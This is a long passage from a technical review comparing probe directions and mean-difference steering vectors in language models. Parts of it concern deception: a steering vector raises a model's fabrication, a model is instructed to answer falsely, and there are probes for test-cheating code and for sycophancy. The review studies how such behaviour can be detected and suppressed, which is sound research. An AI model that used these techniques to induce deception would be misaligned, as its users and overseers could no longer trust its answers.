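A direction can steer better than a probe's direction and still be unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with mean differences for 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger one later. For each behaviour, they computed the vector from 250 questions with two possible answers and tested it on 500 others. They measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

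Steering worked on average, but on about a third of the questions it moved the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. The share includes questions where the answer barely changed, so a vector with no systematic effect would also have a share of about 50%.

This spread is direct evidence that the gradient varies between inputs, so Belrose's guarantee, which assumes a linear predictor, doesn't protect against such failures.

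Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer, and none was clearly best. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet a behaviour that was hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others. A behaviour's mean-difference vector therefore depends on the prompts used to compute it, and very different vectors can steer the behaviour about equally well.

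Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. One is how closely the difference vectors from individual training pairs agree in direction. Each pair contains the same question twice, once with each of its two answers, and subtracting one hidden state from the other gives the difference vector. The steering vector is the average of these difference vectors. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel and the average represents few of them well.

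*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, divides the typical length of the individual differences by the length of their average. If all the differences are equally long, this ratio is 1 divided by their average cosine with the steering vector. The ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours (a cosine of about 0.5) and above 4 for the least steerable (a cosine below 0.25).

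The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the mean difference, measured as the gap between their averages divided by their standard deviation. Behaviours with a wide separation were easier to steer and had fewer reversed effects. This is compatible with the finding that detection is a poor guide to steering, because Braun compared different behaviours, using the mean difference for each, whereas most of the other studies compared different directions for the same behaviour. A well-separated behaviour can be easier to steer than others even if its best classifier is a poor steering vector.

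The thesis also shows that, even for behaviours that are hard to steer, the Fisher discriminant separates the classes completely and logistic regression leaves very little overlap. This is weak evidence about detection, because Braun measured the separation on the same hidden states used to fit the classifiers, and there were only 1,000 states for 4,096 dimensions. Braun did not steer with these directions, so we don't know whether they would have worked where the mean difference failed.

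Overfitting can also make a mean difference look better than it is. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In a pilot with 52 conversations, a mean difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations it came from, but only 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best result on new questions was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B. The method itself worked, since the same procedure detected perfectly whether the user had objected.

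Aamir and Bin Adil had decided in advance to intervene on the model only if the AUROC reached 0.70, so they never tested whether these directions affect behaviour. The same rule would have excluded the mean differences that steered Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma model.

### What seems to decide the outcome?

The best **token position** for classifying can differ from the best one for steering, even when the method stays the same. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive, but no instruction, to deceive. Logistic-regression probes on the response tokens distinguished deceptive from honest responses with a balanced accuracy of 0.934. At the last prompt token, before the model answered, their accuracy was 0.530, close to chance. But mean differences from that token steered the model better than those from the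 response tokens. One of them raised the average fabrication rating from 6 to 46 out of 100.

A possible reason is that hidden states in the response reflect what the model has already written. A probe can easily recognise a lie from them, but steering with a vector that represents having just lied won't necessarily make a model lie. The comparison isn't exact, because Luikham reports the probe results for layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32.

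The position a direction is taken from probably matters for sycophancy too. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) steered the same Llama model that Bajwa and Poesio used. Their steering directions were mean differences taken at the marker that ends the assistant's turn. Over the range of strengths they tried, the share of sycophantic answers changed by 22 percentage points for factual claims and by 59 for opinions. A mean difference from the end of a reply can change this model's behaviour, so the direction that Bajwa and Poesio left out looks like a serious candidate for steering. But the two studies used different conversations, and Baez and colleagues did not steer with probe weights.

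The layer matters because a probe can still read information after the model has stopped using it. Bajwa and Poesio detected high-stakes awareness best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19, but steered both best at layers 6 to 10. For deception, the detection and steering ranges coincided. In the study of pleasantness, logistic regression fell behind mainly in later layers. The part of the layer may also matter. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary of *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering with probe directions worked in a few attention heads in the middle layers but not in the residual stream.

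The effect of the **concept** is harder to isolate because studies test each concept on different texts. The templated replies may account for much of the sycophancy reversal, just as a mismatch between texts accounted for much of the sentiment exception. Models can also represent the same named concept differently. Baez and colleagues computed vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy and found a cosine of −0.11 between them in Llama, but 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B. A result about "sycophancy" in one of these models may therefore not apply to the other.

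**The outcome measured** can change which direction works best, as the sycophancy results show. Whether steering has to produce a behaviour or stop it also matters. Bajwa and Poesio steered only examples without the behaviour, although a developer would usually want to suppress deception rather than cause it. Luikham tested suppression on a few scenarios in which the model had made something up. Subtracting a mean-difference vector made 86% of the responses honest when the vector came from spontaneous deception and 97% when it came from instructed deception. Random directions of the same strength made 35% honest, so a sizeable part of the apparent success may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

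## Does reading a concept show that the model uses it?

Even when a probe detects false answers almost perfectly, its accuracy shows only that information about whether an answer is false can be read from the hidden state, not that later layers use it. Steering the model or removing this information from its hidden states can help determine whether they do, but the results of both experiments are easy to misread.

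### An older dispute about probes

The dispute began with smaller language models, which researchers probed for grammatical information such as parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warned that a probe might score well by learning the task itself. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels, which a probe can only do by memorising the label for each word. On hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score from memorisation.

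Random labels help separate what the probe has learned from what the hidden states contain, but they don't test whether the model uses the information in those states. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing it should make the model worse at its task. They tested this on BERT, which predicts words in a sentence, using a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, deleted its directions from the hidden states, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the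 same number of random directions. Before deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion (%) | Words correct after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
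| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties by removing information about each from a model's representations. Removing parts of speech did great damage, far more than random deletion did. Removing the starts of phrases did none, although a probe could find them with 85% accuracy. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model was only about 0.09, but with so few properties even a correlation of 0.8 would not have been significant at the 5% level.

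These figures come from words that BERT could see in the sentence, so it had little to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. The matching random deletions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points. BERT may therefore rely slightly on phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word.

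Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) contrasts this result with an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues. They used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that they don't always. These conclusions are compatible, and the experiments also tested different things. Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the model responds to a change in its hidden states, and Elazar and colleagues tested whether it can perform well without the information they removed.

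### Which parts of a truth probe matter to the model?

Tiwari and colleagues applied removal experiments to truth probes. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true, and studied the hidden state just before it answered True or False. Their probe was the truth direction that accounts for negation. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways.

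One ranking ordered features by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with the probe's direction. The other ordered them by how sensitive the answer was to each feature, using the gradient of the model's preference for True over False. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance alone would produce fewer than one, but the overlap is still small.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the hidden state. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and on 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6% of statements, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so garbled output doesn't explain the changes. When they ranked the features on half of the statements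 and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

A further comparison complicates the picture. An optimiser selected the features that contributed most to the probe's score, taking into account both how well each feature aligned with the probe and how active it was. If a feature has an alignment of 0.5 but is inactive, it contributes nothing, whereas a feature with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 20 contributes 2. The optimiser received no information about the model's answers. In the table, every set has 16 features:

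| What was removed | Answers that changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Deleting the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, hardly more than removing the 16 features chosen by alignment and activation. The truth direction therefore affects the model's answers, so the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, sounds stronger than its results. Assuming that the model relies on the features with the largest weights in the probe did fail, because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active.

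The 12% overlap also doesn't measure the share of the probe's features that the model uses, because it compares two rankings that both predict the effect of removal poorly. Removing the features with the largest gradients changed fewer answers than removing any other set except the random one. A gradient measures how the answer would respond if the feature's activation changed, but removing a feature whose activation is already close to zero changes very little.

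Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, with 86 answers changing from True to False and 4 from False to True. The model had originally answered True on 710 of the statements, so most answers could only change to False. Removing the features changed 12% of the True answers and 4% of the False ones, a much smaller imbalance than 86 to 4. This weakens Tiwari and colleagues' interpretation of the imbalance as a sign that the features carry the probe's truth signal.

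These results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe for code that cheats its tests, in Qwen3-8B, but the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on reconstructed states and almost none on the real ones. The method can show which features matter only if the autoencoder's features capture what the probe reads.

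### Reading without control, and control without reading

If reading and control are separate, we should be able to find each without the other. Psychologists call such a pair of findings a double dissociation. Two studies from 2026 seem to provide one finding each.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the finding from behavioural economics that people take more risks after a loss on paper than after a settled one. They computed the difference in mean activations between prompts with settled and open outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. In 91% of new pairs of prompts, the settled version scored higher along this direction. They then steered with it while the model chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 francs and a level of risk between 1 and 5. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they steered towards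 "settled" or "open".

They also found that pairs of prompts that differed more along this direction did not tend to produce bets that differed more. The correlation was 0.07 for bets and practically zero for risk levels. This comparison does not involve steering, so it is separate evidence that the direction has little to do with the model's choices.

The steering result is less conclusive. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled. Strong steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and the model was right only about half the time even without steering. If steering barely changes the model's judgement of whether an outcome is settled, its failure to change a bet is not surprising. This check had problems, including duplicated instructions in some prompts, and all the steering was at a single layer. The steering direction was a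 mean difference, so the tilt of a trained classifier can't explain the failure.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the opposite combination, in which steering works but reading fails. Nadaf computed function vectors by subtracting the average hidden state of prompts without worked examples from that of prompts with them. A function vector can make the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples. Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding matrix to hidden states in earlier layers, to check whether the answer was already readable. Across 72 pairings of twelve tasks with six models, steering and reading both worked in 58, only steering worked in 10, and only reading worked in 3.

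The gap between steering and the lens was clearest for capitals on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering produced the right answer in 88% of cases, while the lens had the right word among its top ten in at most 5.6%. A nonlinear probe, checked with random labels as Hewitt and Liang recommend, recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where the lens had failed. For the colours of objects, however, a probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well as the real probe, so the real probe's score, with the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time, is not good evidence that it recovered the colour from the model.

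However, the vector specifies which task to perform, while the lens was used to look for the answer, such as "Paris". Steering worked best in early layers and answers mostly became readable in late ones, so the layers in between may have computed the answer after steering. Nadaf likewise describes the vectors as instructions rather than answers. A linear probe for "the prompt contains worked examples of this task" might well have succeeded where the lens failed. The scoring may also explain some of the gap between the steering and lens results, because a steered answer counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens covers only the next one.

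So these studies together don't show a double dissociation for a single concept. Sadeghi and Becker's Gemma results come closer to showing the second half, steering without readability, because the mean difference for truthfulness steered the model despite being a poor classifier. But another direction at the same layer detected truthfulness very well, so the information was both readable and available for steering, through different directions.

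### A concept that can be both read and controlled

The direction that best separates two classes can also steer well, as it does for the language a model writes in. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) applied principal component analysis to hidden states for sentences and their translations, then picked the axis that best separated the two languages. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, a push along this axis from English towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same length. A push from Chinese towards English reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 87% for a random push.

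Steering worked in all seven models that Srivastav tested, which came from four families and had between about 1 and 27 billion parameters, although the best layers varied. Removing the axis at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters in Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts from 89% to 18%, while removing it in early and middle layers changed little. Srivastav describes the axis as part of a broader representation of language and doesn't claim that the model strictly needs it.

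Strong control sometimes made the model unusable. With moderate steering, Qwen reasoned in Chinese on 98% of a set of science questions and answered 80.5% correctly, compared with 92% without steering. With strong steering, it always wrote in Chinese but never gave a valid answer.

The choice of language affects nearly every word a model writes, so the later layers almost certainly use it. A bet in a short story need not depend on whether an earlier loss was settled. This difference may explain why a direction that reads the language also controls it, while a direction that reads whether the loss was settled does not control the bet. With pushes of equal size, steering from English to Chinese succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with the language axis and 11.2% with a mean difference, so the two methods are not interchangeable even for language.

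### What a push can show

If steering along a probe's direction has little effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. In LLaMA-2-13B, steering along the logistic-regression direction changed truth judgements far less than steering along the mean-difference direction did. A researcher who had tried only the probe might have concluded that the model hardly used the concept of truth. Probe weights can also change with the penalty and the training sample, so refitting the same probe might have led to a different conclusion.

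The way researchers measure behaviour can also hide an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly from the hidden states, but small pushes along the probe's direction didn't consistently change how often the model answered a rival truthfully. The model never answered truthfully in these trials without steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase, as the paper acknowledges. A push may make a truthful answer much more likely without making it the most likely one, so log odds would be a more sensitive measure than a count of truthful answers.

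A successful push shows that the later layers respond to the direction. It doesn't show that they rely on it when nobody intervenes. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, which are (0, 0, 0) for false statements and (1, 0, 1) for true ones, and the later layers compute

output = 2 × (second entry) + (third entry).

The output is normally 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones, and the difference comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry also tracks truth, but the later layers don't use it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

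The direction (1, 1, 0) detects truth perfectly, with a score of 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. To give a false statement the score of a true one, we add (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output then rises from 0 to 1, as if the statement were true. This addition changes the output through the second entry, which has no role in the model's normal judgements.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this as an illusion, in which an intervention activates a dormant pathway. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), one direction from the earlier study reduced a model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7%, whereas replacing the layer's entire output had hardly any effect. This pattern is not always a sign of an illusion, though, because a direction that the earlier study had validated also had a larger effect than replacing everything at its site. Other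 researchers have replied that effects described as illusory can still be meaningful.

Dormant pathways are one difficulty. Another is that a vector can change truth judgements without being computed from true and false statements, as the steering vector from likely text does.

### What removal can show

Removing a concept tests more directly whether the model uses it. If the model's behavior changes once the concept is gone, the model presumably used it. But this test requires the concept to be gone, and deleting a probe's direction often doesn't remove it.

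*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden state stores a label y twice, as (y, y), and a probe happens to use only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry. If the later layers read the first entry, the model's performance collapses even though the label is still there, but if they read the second, the deletion has no effect even though the model uses the label. Deleting the mean-difference direction, (1, 1), would remove both copies, which is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE.

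Jiang tested this on small models trained to track simple quantities, such as whether the number of ones in a string so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in nearly every run, but the effect on the model varied. A transformer lost almost a third of its accuracy on a task that involved counting open brackets. On the odd-or-even task and another that involved combining permutations, models lost less than 5%, which might suggest that they didn't use the quantity.

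Jiang then used the repeated deletion that Elazar and colleagues had applied to BERT. On the same two tasks, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%. The models had relied on the information, but deleting a single direction had not revealed this.

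After more thorough removal, a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept, because it has lost more of its hidden state. For bracket counting, Jiang's procedure deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random dimensions was enough to reduce accuracy above chance by between 31% and 64%. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this collateral damage and notes that more powerful interventions may cause more of it.

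*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring both problems. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.2 scores only 0.33. Doing nothing is perfectly selective but still scores 0, because its completeness is 0.

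Even complete removal by this standard may leave the model unaffected. In one of Jiang's runs, a new probe performed at chance after 23 deletions, yet the model still solved the odd-or-even task. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form or reached the output by another route. This result shows only that the model could do without the linear form in that run, not that it never uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) also reports that some variables can be decoded but aren't used, both for bracket sequences, where the correct structure is known exactly, and for templated English sentences.

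Other parts of the model can also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that switching off one attention layer made another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, though it was imperfect and noisy. Both studies removed components, not directions, but the same could happen when a direction is removed.

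*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation for some of these cases. Suppose one part of a model adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, and a second part responds by subtracting 2. If we remove the first part, the subtraction stops too, so the score falls by only 3. This can be mistaken for a backup making up the missing 2, although the second part was already active before the removal. In either case, removing a part that contributes a lot can lower the score only a little.

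### Three tests for one direction

A direction can thus face three tests. It should separate examples with the concept from those without it, adding it should change the behaviour in the expected way, and removing it should weaken the behaviour. Few studies run all three on the same direction:

| Direction | Detection | Steering | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in Gemma-2-9B (Tiwari and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.98 | Not reported | 18% of answers changed |
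| Settled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B (Walsh and Barkett) | 91% of new pairs | No consistent effect | Not reported |
| Language in Qwen 3.5-2B (Srivastav) | Chosen to separate the languages | 99% Chinese characters after a push from English | Chinese characters fell from 89% to 18% at the last layer |

Removing a direction doesn't always suppress a behaviour, even if the direction detects and steers it. Some directions for refusal and sycophancy in open models have failed in this way. In some cases the mean-difference direction failed and the logistic regression direction succeeded, and in others the reverse happened.

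One possible reason is that the mean difference contains something besides the concept. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state represents the concept, the second represents the length of the prompt, and later layers use only the first. In the training data, examples with the concept happen to be longer, so their hidden states average (1, 3), while the others average (0, 0). The mean difference is then (1, 3).

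This direction detects the concept well on similar data. Steering with it also works, because adding it raises the first entry by 1, the full difference between the two groups. A new prompt that has the concept and an ordinary length has the hidden state (1, 0). But deleting the direction (1, 3) from that state subtracts only a tenth of (1, 3) and leaves (0.9, −0.3). The later layers still read 0.9 in the first entry, so the behaviour hardly changes.

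On a prompt like those in the training data, with the state (1, 3), the same deletion would leave (0, 0) and the behaviour would disappear. The result of a removal test therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour should run the test on prompts where the concept appears without the features that usually accompany it. If the behaviour survives, deleting this direction is not enough to suppress it, but the model may still use the concept.

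A direction can also pass all three tests without being part of the model's normal computation. In the dormant pathway example, (1, 1, 0) detected truth perfectly, and pushing along it changed the output as if the statement were true. Deleting it turns the state of a true statement, (1, 0, 1), into (0.5, −0.5, 1). The output is then 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, the value for a false statement. The output changes only because the deletion pushes the second entry below zero, which never happens naturally, so the result doesn't show that the model normally relies on this direction.

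*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests ways to catch such cases. One way is to remove the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output and repeat the experiment. In the example, this leaves (0, 1, 0). True and false statements both have a value of zero along this direction, so giving one the other's value no longer has any effect. Another way is to check how much natural hidden states vary along the part that produces the effect. If they hardly vary, the model can't be using that part to tell true statements from false ones.

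## Can one direction do both jobs?

A developer who uses a probe to detect a behaviour may also want to suppress it, and using the same vector for both would be convenient. They could train one vector for both jobs, or keep the probe's direction and calculate how far to push the model's activations along it. They could also detect with one direction and steer with another, using the detector's output to determine when to steer.

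### Training one vector for both jobs

On AxBench, ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the mean difference and steered more than twice as well. Wu and colleagues designed it to learn a single vector w, of length 1, from example answers that contain the concept. Training repeats these steps:

1. Score every token by the dot product of w with its hidden state, and set negative scores to 0.
2. Average the k highest scores.
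3. Add w, multiplied by this average, to the hidden state of every token.
4. Run the remaining layers and calculate how probable the model finds the example answer.
5. Adjust w to make the answer more probable, with a penalty on all scores outside the k highest.

For example, if k is 2 and five tokens score 6, 4, 0.5, 0 and 0, every hidden state shifts by 5w, and the penalty applies only to the score of 0.5.

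Wu and colleagues describe this as combining the training of a probe and a steering vector, but their loss has no term for misclassified examples. The vector w learns to detect because its scores set the size of the push during training. If every token scored 0, there would be no push, and w couldn't make the example answers more probable. After training, they steer with w as they do with the mean difference, at a strength tuned for each concept.

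A probe's loss depends only on hidden states and labels. ReFT-r1's loss depends on the model's output, so each training step uses information about how the later layers respond. In the two-dimensional example, where the mean difference is (1, 0), labelled hidden states could not reveal that the later layers read (0.5, 1), however many there were. Training through the output could reveal this, because a vector with a positive second entry would raise the probability of the example answers more than (1, 0) does.

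ReFT-r1 had the highest AUROC in three of the four combinations of model and layer. In the fourth, layer 31 of the larger Gemma model, its AUROC fell to 0.869, below the mean difference (0.921) and the probe (0.942), though it still steered far better than either. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that features in late layers tend to affect the output strongly but are poor at detecting what is in the input.

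Training on the output is not enough by itself. The supervised steering vector learns from the same example answers, without the scoring step, and had the lowest steering score on AxBench even though its training rewarded nothing but steering. There are several plausible reasons:

- Each concept had only 72 example answers, and the vector has thousands of entries, so it can pick up peculiarities of those answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and imitating its style also makes them more probable.
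- During training, the model predicts each word after reading the earlier words of the example answer, which may already mention the concept. On a new prompt, the model has to introduce the concept itself.
- The vector learns its own length during training, but the test multiplied it by its highest score and a tuned factor. The push could therefore be much longer or shorter than the one the vector had learned to use.

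ReFT-r1 shares the first two problems, so they can't explain the whole difference. The supervised vector's performance also depends a lot on the setup, since it beat the mean difference on the smaller Gemma model in Yang and colleagues' retest.

### Keeping the probe and calculating the push

If a probe gives a hidden state a score above some limit c, the shortest push that brings the score down to c is

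v = w · (c − w·h) / (w·w).

Adding one unit of w raises the score by w·w, so the fraction is the number of units needed. If the score is already at or below c, the push is zero. For example, with h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2 and the probe's probability is 0.88. Lowering the probability to 0.5 requires a score of 0, so the push is −2w, or (−1.2, −1.6). The new state is (0.8, −0.6).

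Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) derive this rule from control theory in *LiSeCo* and apply it at every layer after the eighth, for every token the model generates. The user chooses the highest probability p that the probe may assign to a class such as toxic text, which sets c = ln(p / (1 − p)). The rule guarantees that the probe's score stays within this limit at each of these layers, but the text may still be toxic because the later layers may not respond to the probe's direction.

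In practice, one direction often did both jobs. Cheng and Amo Alonso steered Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B away from toxic and negative text and from English to Spanish. Stricter limits made the text less toxic and negative in all three models, and it stayed about as natural as without steering, measured by how well another language model could predict it. But even the strictest limits did not remove toxicity or negativity completely, and Cheng and Amo Alonso concluded that being able to decode a concept linearly doesn't guarantee exact linear control over it.

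Probe accuracy was a poor predictor of steering range here too. The probes classified held-out texts more accurately for toxicity (about 90%) than for sentiment (about 80%), but steering could vary sentiment over a wider range.

For Spanish, the average probability that the output was in the right language was 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. On prompts containing computer code, which were unlike the probe's training data, it was 0.89 for Llama and 0.93 for Mistral but only 0.29 for Gemma. On such prompts, Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead. The probe was trained only to tell English from Spanish, so it did not have to learn to distinguish Spanish from other Romance languages.

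The amount of training data may have helped these probes. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the toxicity and sentiment probes on 24,000 texts each, several times the number of dimensions, so a shortage of data should have distorted their directions less than in many other studies. Steering many layers at once may also have helped. For toxicity and sentiment, however, the classifier that graded the steered text had also labelled the training texts, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes. The main comparisons included a difference between a single pair of prompts, such as "hate" and "love", but not the mean difference between two classes of text, so we can't tell whether the mean difference would have steered better with the same rule.

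### Calibrating the push on real errors

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula to reduce a model's mistakes. Its method, MERA, fits a linear regression at each layer to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the predicted error is 0.8 and the limit is 0.3, the push lowers the predicted error by 0.5.

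MERA chooses the limit by testing ten values on a separate set of 210 or 250 labelled questions. It keeps the value that raises accuracy most, provided that the gain exceeds

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)),

where K is the number of limits tested, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk of a false positive. With K = 10, N = 250 and δ = 0.01, accuracy has to rise by more than 12 percentage points. If no limit passes, MERA doesn't steer at all. The formula assumes that each question contributes a value between 0 and 1, but steering can change the result on a question by anything from −1 to 1. Strictly, the guarantee would need a margin twice as large.

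Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on spam detection, questions about financial news, financial sentiment and two sets of exam questions. They divided each gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain and each loss by the original accuracy, so the score runs from −1 to 1. They repeated the procedure with a logistic-regression probe and with a mean difference. The average score over the 60 published combinations of model, task and way of reading the answer was 0.18 for the error probe, 0.08 for the mean difference and 0.02 for logistic regression.

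This is one of the clearest cases in which a probe's direction did better than the mean difference. Calculating how far to push mattered a great deal, because adding the error probe's weights without that calculation changed accuracy very little in most cases. A probe direction that seems unable to steer may therefore just need a larger push.

But the setup of the comparison favoured the error probe. Hedström and colleagues computed the mean difference from only the 100 training examples with the highest error and the 100 with the lowest. The ten limits also lay between 0 and 1, which suits the error probe because its score estimates an error in that range. A score along the mean difference isn't tied to that range, so the limits that would have worked well for it may have been far from these ten.

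On some tasks, the error probe may have raised accuracy mainly by steering models towards the more common answer, without making them better at telling the cases apart. On the yes/no questions about financial news, the six models began with accuracies between 33% and 64% when their answers came from the last token of the prompt. After steering with the error probe, all six scored between 66% and 69%, close to the 68% or so that a model would score by always answering "no". On spam detection, the three largest gains all brought accuracy to near 89%, close to the 86% share of the more common label. Hedström and colleagues suggest calibrating on a measure other than accuracy when the labels are unbalanced.

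### Separate probes for reading and control

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a chatbot with a dashboard that shows the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change them. In one test, the chatbot offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after an intervention set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

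The dashboard uses different directions for display and control, but both are the weights of logistic-regression probes trained on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's hidden states. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat wrote the training conversations, playing users with assigned attributes. The reading and control probes differ only in which token's hidden state they were trained on. For the reading probes, Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute), and used its last token. For the control probes, they used the last token of the user's final message, just before the model would normally answer.

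To test control, the researchers steered the model towards two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its user. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attribute | Reading accuracy, reading probe (%) | Reading accuracy, control probe (%) | Steering success, reading probe (%) | Steering success, control probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
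| Age | 98 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Gender | 94 | 91 | 80 | 93 |
| Education | 96 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 95 | 93 | 97 |

The control probes steered better for every attribute but classified slightly less accurately. The steering differences total 12 questions out of 120, with 30 questions per attribute. Chen and colleagues moved the same distance along both kinds of probe direction, using layers and a strength they had chosen for the control probes. This may have favoured the control probes.

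The control probes' advantage probably comes from the token they were trained on, as in Luikham's experiments on deception. Averaging can't explain it, since all the directions are classifier weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that the end of the user's message works better because the model is then preparing to carry out many different requests, whereas the added sentence prepares it only to name the attribute. The experiment also shows that classifier weights can steer quite well, though it didn't compare them with the mean difference.

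### Letting a probe decide when to steer

Steering every input can harm the ones that need no change. Using one direction as a probe and steering along another only when the probe's score is high can prevent some of this harm.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset, using the same three models from their other experiments. The models could answer "I don't know". For each question, a model gave its most likely answer and then five randomly sampled answers. If none of the six was correct, a wrong first answer counted as a confident error when at least four samples repeated it, and as an uncertain error when at most two did.

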